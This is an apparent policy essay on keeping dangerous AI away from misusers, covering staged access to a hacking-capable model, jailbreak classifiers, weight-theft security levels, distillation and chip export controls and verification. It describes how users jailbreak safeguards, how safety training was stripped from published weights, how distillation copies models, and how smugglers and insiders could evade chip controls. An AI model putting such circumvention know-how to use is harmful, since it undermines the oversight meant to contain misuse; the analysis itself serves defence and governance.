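Defenders could estimate how many flaws remain in a program by having two models search it independently. If one model finds 80 flaws, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the program probably has about 100 in total (80 × 50 ÷ 40), and the two models have found 90 of them. If only two are on both lists, the estimate is 2,000, of which the models have found 128. The true number may be higher, because both models may miss the same difficult flaws. Governments could also track the gap between when users install important repairs and when attacks on the same flaws appear, which matters more to users such as hospitals than test scores do.

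For cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI could secretly check whether models six or twelve months older can find the same weaknesses. That would give a rough estimate of when others might find them. Governments could compare this estimate with the share of important systems that had switched.

Researchers need to run larger trials of hands-on biology work, using the latest models and people at several levels of skill. Governments could measure their defences without waiting for an attack. They could place harmless orders that look suspicious to see whether DNA companies notice them, and run exercises to time each step from the first sick patient to the first million doses of a vaccine.

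The argument about superintelligence is the hardest to test, but researchers could start with existing models. They could have an older model defend a network against a newer one and measure how much extra compute the older model needs to match it. Repeating this with wider gaps would show how fast the required compute grows. If a six-month gap took ten times as much compute and a one-year gap took a hundred times as much, defenders might be able to supply either amount. At the same rate, a two-year gap would take ten thousand times as much, which hardly any defender could supply.

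## Whether dangerous models can be kept from bad actors

Until defences improve, safety depends partly on keeping the most dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Outsiders can gain a model's abilities by using it through the developer's service, by copying its weights, or by training another model to imitate its answers (distillation). Each route requires different protection. A filter can stop a customer from using a model to attack a hospital, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter.

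### Deciding who can use a model

Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the answers. The developer can therefore see what people ask for, block an answer, or close an account.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also use classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block answers that look dangerous. Some users get around these safeguards with techniques called jailbreaks. If the safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. But a banned user may open another account unless the developer checks identities.

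Identity checks also help with requests that could be either harmless or dangerous. A request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from its maintainers or from a criminal. Blocking all such requests would deprive defenders of help, and allowing them all would help attackers. A developer can instead allow more requests from people who have shown who they are and what work they do. With staged access, the developer also gives those people a new model before everyone else, so they have time to prepare.

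### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried staged access on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview. In April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were all to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software before attackers had similar AI. Fixing a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the fix, including people who have never used the model.

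The model found flaws that people and automated tests had missed for years. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

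Progress was much slower in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real flaws and 62% were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had repaired 75 of them. Counting flaws of every severity, they had repaired 97 of 1,596, according to the figures that Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

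Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more repairs soon. But it had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Including the 455 that maintainers had apparently not repaired, Anthropic knew of nearly 1,300 serious flaws that attackers could still use. Staged access had therefore produced a list of unrepaired flaws that was also worth stealing.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the details private, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much safer the programme has made anyone.

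Anthropic also failed to restrict the model to the people it had chosen. A small group that included one of its contractors used Mythos Preview without permission, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the project, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access because the group did not have a copy of the model's weights. But outsiders could get in through any partner or contractor, and a model that only a few organisations may use is an attractive target.

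### Defenders who were not on the list

Organisations outside the programme would benefit from its repairs only if they installed them. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals, utilities and port authorities are especially exposed. They run important systems but have long spent too little on security. They got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had other targets. As AI makes attacks cheaper, criminals may no longer need to be so selective.

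Giving a hospital access to Mythos Preview would not solve this problem by itself. The hospital would also need money to pay for the model and staff who could use it, check its suggestions and install fixes without interrupting patient care. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

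Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to speed up the development and distribution of Covid vaccines. It would identify the defenders most in need, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to help install those tools. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly recommends that Congress fund help for small businesses, open-source developers and local utilities. Staged access only gives these organisations time, and they need money and staff to use it.

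On 2 June, six days before Ee and Kraprayoon published their article, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With the new members, the programme had about 200 organisations, at most about one for every thousand who would need such tools.

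In August Anthropic began letting security companies build Claude Mythos 5 into products that return only a specific result, such as a suggested repair or a warning (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A hospital that buys such a product benefits from the model without direct access to it, so it can't ask the model to write an attack. This is probably a better way to protect small organisations than adding them to a list of trusted users, because it requires less expertise from them and gives an intruder less to misuse.

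### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Glasswing. It offered the same underlying model to selected defenders as Claude Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards, and to everyone else as Claude Fable 5. If classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many conversations.

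Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, and didn't find one. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice an attacker in time.

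The classifiers inconvenience many innocent people. According to Anthropic, they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose 1,000 out of ten million sessions are malicious. If the classifiers intervene in 4% of all sessions and catch every malicious one, they flag 400,000 sessions, of which 399,000 are innocent. Stricter filters can stop more attacks, but they also drive away more customers, which a developer with close competitors may not want to do.

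Only a week before the release, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. It may have finished them in that week, but outsiders had little time to check. Waiting longer would have given defenders some time, though perhaps not much, because a developer can delay only its own model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and that the model scored almost as well as Mythos on hacking tests.

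The US government was not satisfied with the safeguards. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching off both models for everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately. A developer that doesn't know who its users are can enforce a rule about who may use its model only by cutting off everyone.

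The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same. The company still trained another classifier, which blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, a result that Bove (2026) called a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

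Part of the dispute was about how much a single jailbreak matters. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to rate jailbreaks. The ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these.

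By October, Anthropic had replaced its single list of trusted defenders with three levels of access. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security, and building the tools for them | Organisations | 75 |
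| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must show official photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also vouch for measures such as background checks and provide evidence of their security work. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but the higher levels take much longer.

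These checks reduce the risk from strangers, but they give whoever runs them a lot of power. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies. A company that Anthropic rejects can now try OpenAI, whose Trusted Access for Cyber programme admits a broader group of vetted users. If there were only one project, a rejected company would have no other provider to try. The project could also refuse its political opponents the tools they needed to protect themselves, and present the refusal as a security measure.

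### Five levels of security for weights

All of these controls depend on the weights staying with the developer, which cannot take back a copy once it has been stolen or published. Retraining a copy to stop refusing harmful requests can also be cheap. Researchers at the non-profit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

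How well a developer protects its model weights is usually described using five security levels from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines each level by the attacker it should be able to stop. The report also identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

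| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Someone trying simple attacks at random |
| 2 | Opportunistic criminals | A gang that sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of companies |
| 3 | Well-resourced criminal groups and disloyal employees | Lapsus$, a group that stole data from Nvidia and Microsoft |
| 4 | States making a moderate effort | A capable state that has many more important targets |
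| 5 | The most capable states making a top-priority effort | A major power determined to obtain a particular model |

The top two levels differ largely in how high a priority the developer is for a state attacker. A state may have skills that it rarely uses, because each use of a secret flaw risks exposing it. Level 4 might be enough for a developer that is low on the state's list of targets. Level 5 is for a developer near the top, where the leading AGI project would probably be. Level 5 security has to resist organisations whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements.

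The size of a model's weights helps defenders. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the data centre can send out no more than ten megabytes per second. Copying the whole model would take more than two days even if the thief used the entire connection, giving defenders some time to notice. A developer can also keep fewer copies and give fewer people access to them.

A developer's research methods are much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation, and a rival with enough chips might then use it to train its own model without obtaining the developer's weights.

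### How well developers protect their weights

In February 2024, most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, according to Jeffrey Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish runs Palisade Research and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put them at about level 3. If both estimates are right, developers can now keep out most criminals but not a determined state. Neither estimate is official, and the developers' defences are largely secret.

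Their plans also fell short of the highest level. In 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared three developers' promises. Anthropic said it would protect its weights against states by the time AI could dramatically speed up AI progress, but gave few details of how. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a standard later. A state that stole a model capable of speeding up AI research could use it to develop the next one, so security that arrived a year late might not help much.

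Ladish argues that companies won't reach level 5 on their own because it would cost too much. He guesses it might take about a third of an AI company's budget, so a rival that ignored security could spend 50% more on everything else. He also cites a RAND estimate that some of the necessary research could take five years. Companies have a reason to protect their weights because losing them would hurt the company, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

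Harris and Harris (2025) gave a much more alarming account in *America's Superintelligence Project*, concluding that China's ruling party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI developer. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. In their earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher repeated a joke that their own lab was China's leading AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

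The claim about stolen weights is unconfirmed. Harris and Harris rely heavily on anonymous sources, and the public version of their work has many redactions. Chinese models still trail the best American ones by several months, but this is only weak evidence against constant theft, because a government might use stolen weights in secret instead of letting a company release the model. Ladish also thought it likely that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets.

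The confirmed incidents are less serious. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained information about its technology, though reportedly not its models. A former Google engineer stole trade secrets about AI for Chinese companies. Also in 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody put them online within about a week. No leading American developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. But developers might not know if one had happened. Ladish argues that victims never detect most attacks by states, since leaked lists of American intelligence targets include many break-ins that nobody had reported.

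### Would one project be harder to rob?

Ladish thinks security would be much easier with fewer developers. Even if a government required every company to reach level 5, some would do it badly, and a thief could target the least secure one. If three developers had equally good models and each had a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. By this measure, a single project would be safer unless its own risk were almost three times each company's.

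A single AGI project might well face a higher risk of theft, because it would be the only place to steal an AGI model. In 2024, Forethought's researchers expected a single project to have stronger defences but also to face more determined thieves. China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, for example, even though it was a single programme and the government had every reason to protect designs that had cost more than $50 billion. According to Ladish, the thieves started with less secure companies among the many that worked on the aircraft and used them to reach others.

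An AGI project would also depend on many suppliers. Harris and Harris found that American data centres use important Chinese-made components, some of which China could use for spying or sabotage, and that replacing these suppliers would take years. Merging the American developers wouldn't change where their equipment came from, and it might put the same compromised part into everything the country used to build AGI.

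The effect of a larger staff on security depends on what the staff can access. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a spy each year. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one spy in a year is about 5%, and with 5,000 it is 39%. A single project could employ thousands of people and still give very few of them access to the model weights. Restricting access to research methods would be much harder, because researchers need to share ideas to work together. A merger would also let one spy learn the best ideas of companies that now keep secrets from each other.

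The consequences of a theft would also depend on the number of projects. If a thief steals one of three similar models, the other two developers still have models as good as the stolen one and may be able to help contain the damage. If a thief steals the only model, it is then also held by someone willing to steal, which removes the main safety benefit of having one project. Harris and Harris fear a worse case, in which China waits until an American project is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, and then secretly sabotages the original. A single project would therefore need much better security than three separate ones to be equally safe.

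Companies can get much of the security help they need without merging. Ladish argues that only governments can test defences as a hostile state would, because no private tester can legally plant spies or threaten people. Governments can also provide armed guards and help to screen staff. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND levels, proposes a national programme to develop better protection for hardware, software, staff and buildings. Several companies could use the results, and governments could require them all to, so that none gains an advantage by neglecting security.

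Even Ladish doesn't want governments to take over completely. He points out that spies have broken into American security agencies too, and that technology companies employ many of the best defenders. He also worries about a government having a monopoly on such powerful AI. He favours some kind of partnership, but says he doesn't know exactly what it should look like. The need for security supports shared defences more than it supports a single project, unless some developers can't or won't meet the standard.

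### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, an imitator sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to answer the same way. This doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing from among them. If the original gives word w the probability p(w) and the imitator gives it q(w), training the imitator means reducing this quantity, which measures how badly its predictions fit the original's:

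−Σ p(w) log q(w)

It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A customer usually sees only the words the original chose, not the probabilities, so the imitator has to learn from many examples. With enough examples, the imitator's probabilities will tend towards the original's on the kinds of question it has seen.

Examples cost little compared with developing a frontier model. At its launch, Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, plus a smaller amount for the questions. The imitator would still need a fairly capable model to start with and the chips to train it. That model would also learn little about subjects the questions didn't cover, or abilities the original model's safeguards kept hidden.

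When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities, a practice called distillation, to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It warned that such copies could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of a suspected distillation attempt, the request goes to Opus 4.8, so the imitator learns from a weaker model. Keeping records for 30 days may also help reveal patterns that no single request would show.

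But distillation is hard for the classifiers to detect, because a question asked to collect training data can be identical to one from an ordinary customer. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation "profoundly difficult to stop". A developer could shorten the model's answers, limit each customer's use, or sell only finished products, like the security tools that return a single repair. Each of these would also make the model less useful to honest customers.

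Distillation shortens a developer's lead in any ability it sells access to. Estimates of how long American developers will stay ahead at hacking vary widely. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind, while CSIS reported that most assessments said China either already had similar abilities or was likely to develop them in slightly less than a year. Nobody has shown publicly how much of China's progress comes from distillation and how much from its own research. Better protection against distillation could lengthen the American lead if distillation contributes a lot, but if it contributes little, the protection could annoy developers' customers for almost no benefit.

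Imitators can learn only from models they can use, so a developer could have a small lead in the models it sells and a much larger one in those it keeps to itself, especially during an intelligence explosion. A developer that wants to stay ahead therefore has a good reason to stop selling its best models, and Cotra fears that this kind of secrecy would let a company overpower governments. Her proposal to make companies sell every model they use internally would help rivals catch up, partly by giving them more to copy, but it would help reckless rivals as much as careful ones.

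Rivals can also catch up without copying anything. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, when only Anthropic's selected partners were supposed to have access to Mythos, so OpenAI probably made most of that progress on its own. Even perfect control over access, weights and distillation would not stop another capable developer from making the same discoveries. A project that wanted to remain the only one would have to prevent others from training such models.

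## Whether control of chips can stop a rogue project

A rival needs chips as well as ideas to train its own model. If governments controlled the chips, they might be able to stop a rogue project (one that secretly breaks the limits other developers accept), even if its developers already knew how to build AGI.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to control compute instead of data or algorithms. Large amounts of compute are detectable, because thousands of chips in one place need a big building and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, because two groups can't both own the same chip, while any number of people can copy an algorithm. It is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and work out the most those chips could compute in a month. Finally, only a few suppliers make the chips.

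Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. Factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, print the circuits using machines that only ASML makes. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, supply nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. Other firms build the chips into servers and ship them to data centres. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI found. A government with influence over ASML or TSMC can therefore affect almost every advanced chip before anybody buys it, but afterwards it has to track many separate shipments. China is trying to build its own supply chain, led by Huawei, that would be outside American control.

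### A hidden project with 100,000 chips

Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put total sales at about 20 million units by the end of 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 32 million units by the middle of 2026. The Epoch figures in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply a higher total of about 44 million. A hidden project with 100,000 units would have between 0.2% and 0.3% of the world's AI compute.

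That would be enough to train a frontier model, though slowly. The highest estimate of training compute in Epoch's database is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that in practice. The time needed is the number of operations divided by the speed of the whole cluster:

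9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.35 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nine months

The project would also need compute for experiments. If the experiments used as much compute as the final run, the project would take eighteen months in total, although stolen research methods could shorten this. Meanwhile, other developers would move ahead. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so after nine months the largest training runs would probably be three times as large.

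The hidden project would therefore struggle to overtake the leaders unless it discovered much better methods. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million units and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch studied, used about 615,000. A project with 0.3% of the world's compute could much more plausibly produce a weapon than gain a decisive strategic advantage.

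The project would be harder to find now than it once was. At the same ratio of power to compute as OpenAI's data centres, it would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as 86,000 average American homes. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre had 100,000 units. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since then, and the 60 or so giant sites in Liang's report average about 200,000 units each. Investigators could still spot a 110-megawatt building from its power supply and cooling equipment, but they would have to work out which of many similar buildings was breaking the rules.

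Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, allows for governments failing to trace 1.5% of chips. Today that would be roughly 480,000 to 660,000 chips, enough for five or six such projects, or for one that could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in six to eight weeks. Plan A's estimate that a secret project would need over a decade to become dominant may still be right, because dominance takes much more than one training run. But 1.5% is worryingly high for anyone who fears a single dangerous model more than a dominant project.

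### What American export rules cover

Export controls are the most developed tool for limiting access to chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, alternately loosening and tightening the rules. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China. The eligible chips include Nvidia's H200, a more recent model than the H100, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

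Among other conditions, the Federal Register text caps a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number that go to American customers for use in the United States. This cap is generous, since a company that sold a million H200s in the United States could apply to send 500,000 to China, five times as many as the hidden project needs. Buyers must also check who is using the chips remotely.

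A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to prevent this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

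"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export law, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would take about a century to match GPT-6 Astra's training run. Splitting a large training run across many data centres would not avoid the limit, because the data centres would have to be linked and the rule adds together those linked to work as one. The limit is low enough to cover any serious attempt at frontier training. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, may be a bigger gap. The same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is using them for.

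### The evidence on smuggling

A licence shows that a sale was legal, but not where the chip is a year later. On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Chinese national accused of using front companies to send Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the people involved shipped the real servers to China, then showed American inspectors replicas (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). They also allege that one of the man's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. The indictment adds to an earlier case involving employees of the server maker Super Micro. In a separate case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Prosecutors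 still have to prove these charges in court.

If a server costs $40,000 per chip, $300 million buys about 7,500 chips. The hidden project would need thirteen operations of that size, at a total of about $4 billion. One large buyer could supply it more easily. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, which also appears in the December indictment, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. At the same price, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, and the project would need only a third of them. Nobody has publicly established how many, if any, reached China.

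Smuggling on this scale gives investigators many chances to detect it. If 100,000 chips travel in 100 shipments and inspectors have a 5% chance of catching each shipment, the smugglers have only a 0.6% chance of getting them all through. But this assumes that the inspections are independent. If inspectors can't tell a replica from a real server, the same trick may work every time.

The controls affect how much AI China can develop more than whether it can develop any. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million units at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or those they used abroad, according to Epoch estimates in the newsletter *Weekly*. If they pooled these, they could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in under a month. A terrorist group would struggle to find $4 billion and a power station's worth of electricity even without export controls. The controls probably make the most difference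 to wealthy companies and smaller states, which could afford a frontier project but can't make their own chips.

### Keeping track of chips after the sale

A chip register would record who owned each chip and where it was. In the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, one of Sastry's co-authors, suggested listing everyone with more than 5,000 chips. He thought fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were then using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

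A register would make even small random inspections useful. Suppose it listed 32 million chips and 100,000 of them had gone to a hidden project. If inspectors physically checked 1,000 of the listed chips at random, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, such as careless record-keeping, so inspectors would need to follow up each case. They would also have to test the chips they found to rule out replicas. Governments have not built an international register, and if they started now, they would have to find millions of chips already sold.

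Location checks could detect a missing chip without an inspector visiting the site. A computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the computer is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly can't be in China. A replica server couldn't sign a reply because it wouldn't have the key.

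The check can't show who is using the chip or what for. An owner might also extract the key and put it in another device, or disconnect the chip, in which case inspectors would learn only that it had stopped responding. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for customers, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. Heim warns that policymakers put too much faith in hardware, since people with physical access to a chip have many ways to tamper with it.

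Heim regards cloud companies as a useful point of control because their customers rent chips without possessing them. A company can cut off a customer at any time, and it knows from its bills how many chips the customer used and for how long, so it can calculate the largest model the customer could have trained. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of full speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

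The bills don't show what the operations were for. Cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers run, and Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor, partly because it trusts that promise. A customer could also spread its work among several providers, so a government would have to combine their reports, and those reports would still miss developers with their own data centres. The European Union already makes developers report models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The United States had a similar requirement under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The new American export rule requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which is different from requiring reports of every large training run.

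### Checking what a data centre is doing

The hardest task is to verify that a known data centre isn't training a forbidden model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer keeps a full record of each training run. An inspector picks a few points in the record, repeats the training from one saved version of the model to the next, and checks that the resulting weights match the fingerprint. A developer that lied about its training would have to invent a false record that produced the same weights.

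If 1% of a data centre's chips were working on a forbidden model, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The inspector would still have to recognise the forbidden work, which is becoming harder because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and learn from the results. Most of the computing in this kind of training goes into generating the attempts, which looks a lot like running a finished model for customers.

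Sastry and colleagues also describe a way to prevent large training runs without monitoring them. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data outside a small group. Customers could still run finished models, but they would have difficulty combining thousands of chips to train a new one. Developers might get around this by inventing training methods that need less communication between chips.

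These methods are mostly still being researched. They need chips that can produce records nobody can forge, and ways to inspect a company's work without exposing its secrets or its customers' data. But they matter a great deal for preventing misuse by insiders. The leaders of a frontier developer wouldn't have to smuggle chips, because 100,000 units is less than 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If they used their chips to train a model with a secret loyalty, export controls, registers and location checks wouldn't detect it, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

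### When a dangerous model needs fewer chips

Chip controls also weaken as training methods improve. The table shows how many H100s a project would need to match GPT-6 Astra in nine months at two rates of progress. The faster rate is the tenfold yearly improvement that *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* estimates, and the slower one is only for comparison.

| Years from now | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
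|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 |

The project would fall below the 760-chip limit in the American rule after a little over two years at the faster rate, or about four and a half years at the slower one. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but Sastry and colleagues advise them not to regulate small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, though they accept that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

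Heim answers that the largest developers will use the better methods too and so should stay ahead, which would give defenders stronger AI than most attackers have. In 2023, he and his interviewer thought that control might remain workable for a decade or two. That period would be much shorter if methods really improve tenfold each year.

A thief who steals a finished model doesn't have to wait for better methods, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. If the model needs 2 × 10¹² operations to produce each token and the thief's chips work at 20% of full speed, a hundred H100s could produce 10,000 tokens per second. That could keep 200 copies of the model working day and night, each writing 50 tokens per second. This could be enough for a serious hacking campaign, using only 0.0003% of the world's chips. Chip controls therefore offer more protection against an intelligence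 explosion in the wrong hands than against a single attack.

### Power for whoever controls the chips

If chip controls worked perfectly, whoever ran them could decide who was allowed to build AGI. The United States is the obvious candidate because most of the world's AI compute is there and it has influence over the companies that make the chips. A president could refuse chips to a reckless developer, but could also refuse them to a careful one that criticised the government, and let a favoured company carry on alone. That would leave a single project, whose owner would control the chips everyone else needed to catch up.

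The November rule already treats American companies differently. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the five countries with a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This exemption is reasonable if American companies are less likely to pass chips to China. It also makes it easier for an American company than for a Brazilian one to build a data centre in Brazil.

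Sastry and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend limits on what the controllers may do. One option is multiparty control of risky training runs. Heim also mentions an international "compute bank", an agency that would own data centres and give approved users access. Both would make it harder for one country to misuse the controls, but their members would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project.

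Buterin's all-or-nothing weekly approvals for large AI computers could slow AI work worldwide in an emergency, but they couldn't stop only one rogue project. Somebody would need the power to switch off one developer's chips and leave its rivals' running.

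## Whether developers and governments can restrain one another

Nobody would need to switch off a rival's chips if developers held back voluntarily, which several of their leaders say they want to do. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a stronger model than any it had sold before.

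The leaders may have meant what they said. A developer can want everyone to slow down and still race, because it fears being the only one to slow down.

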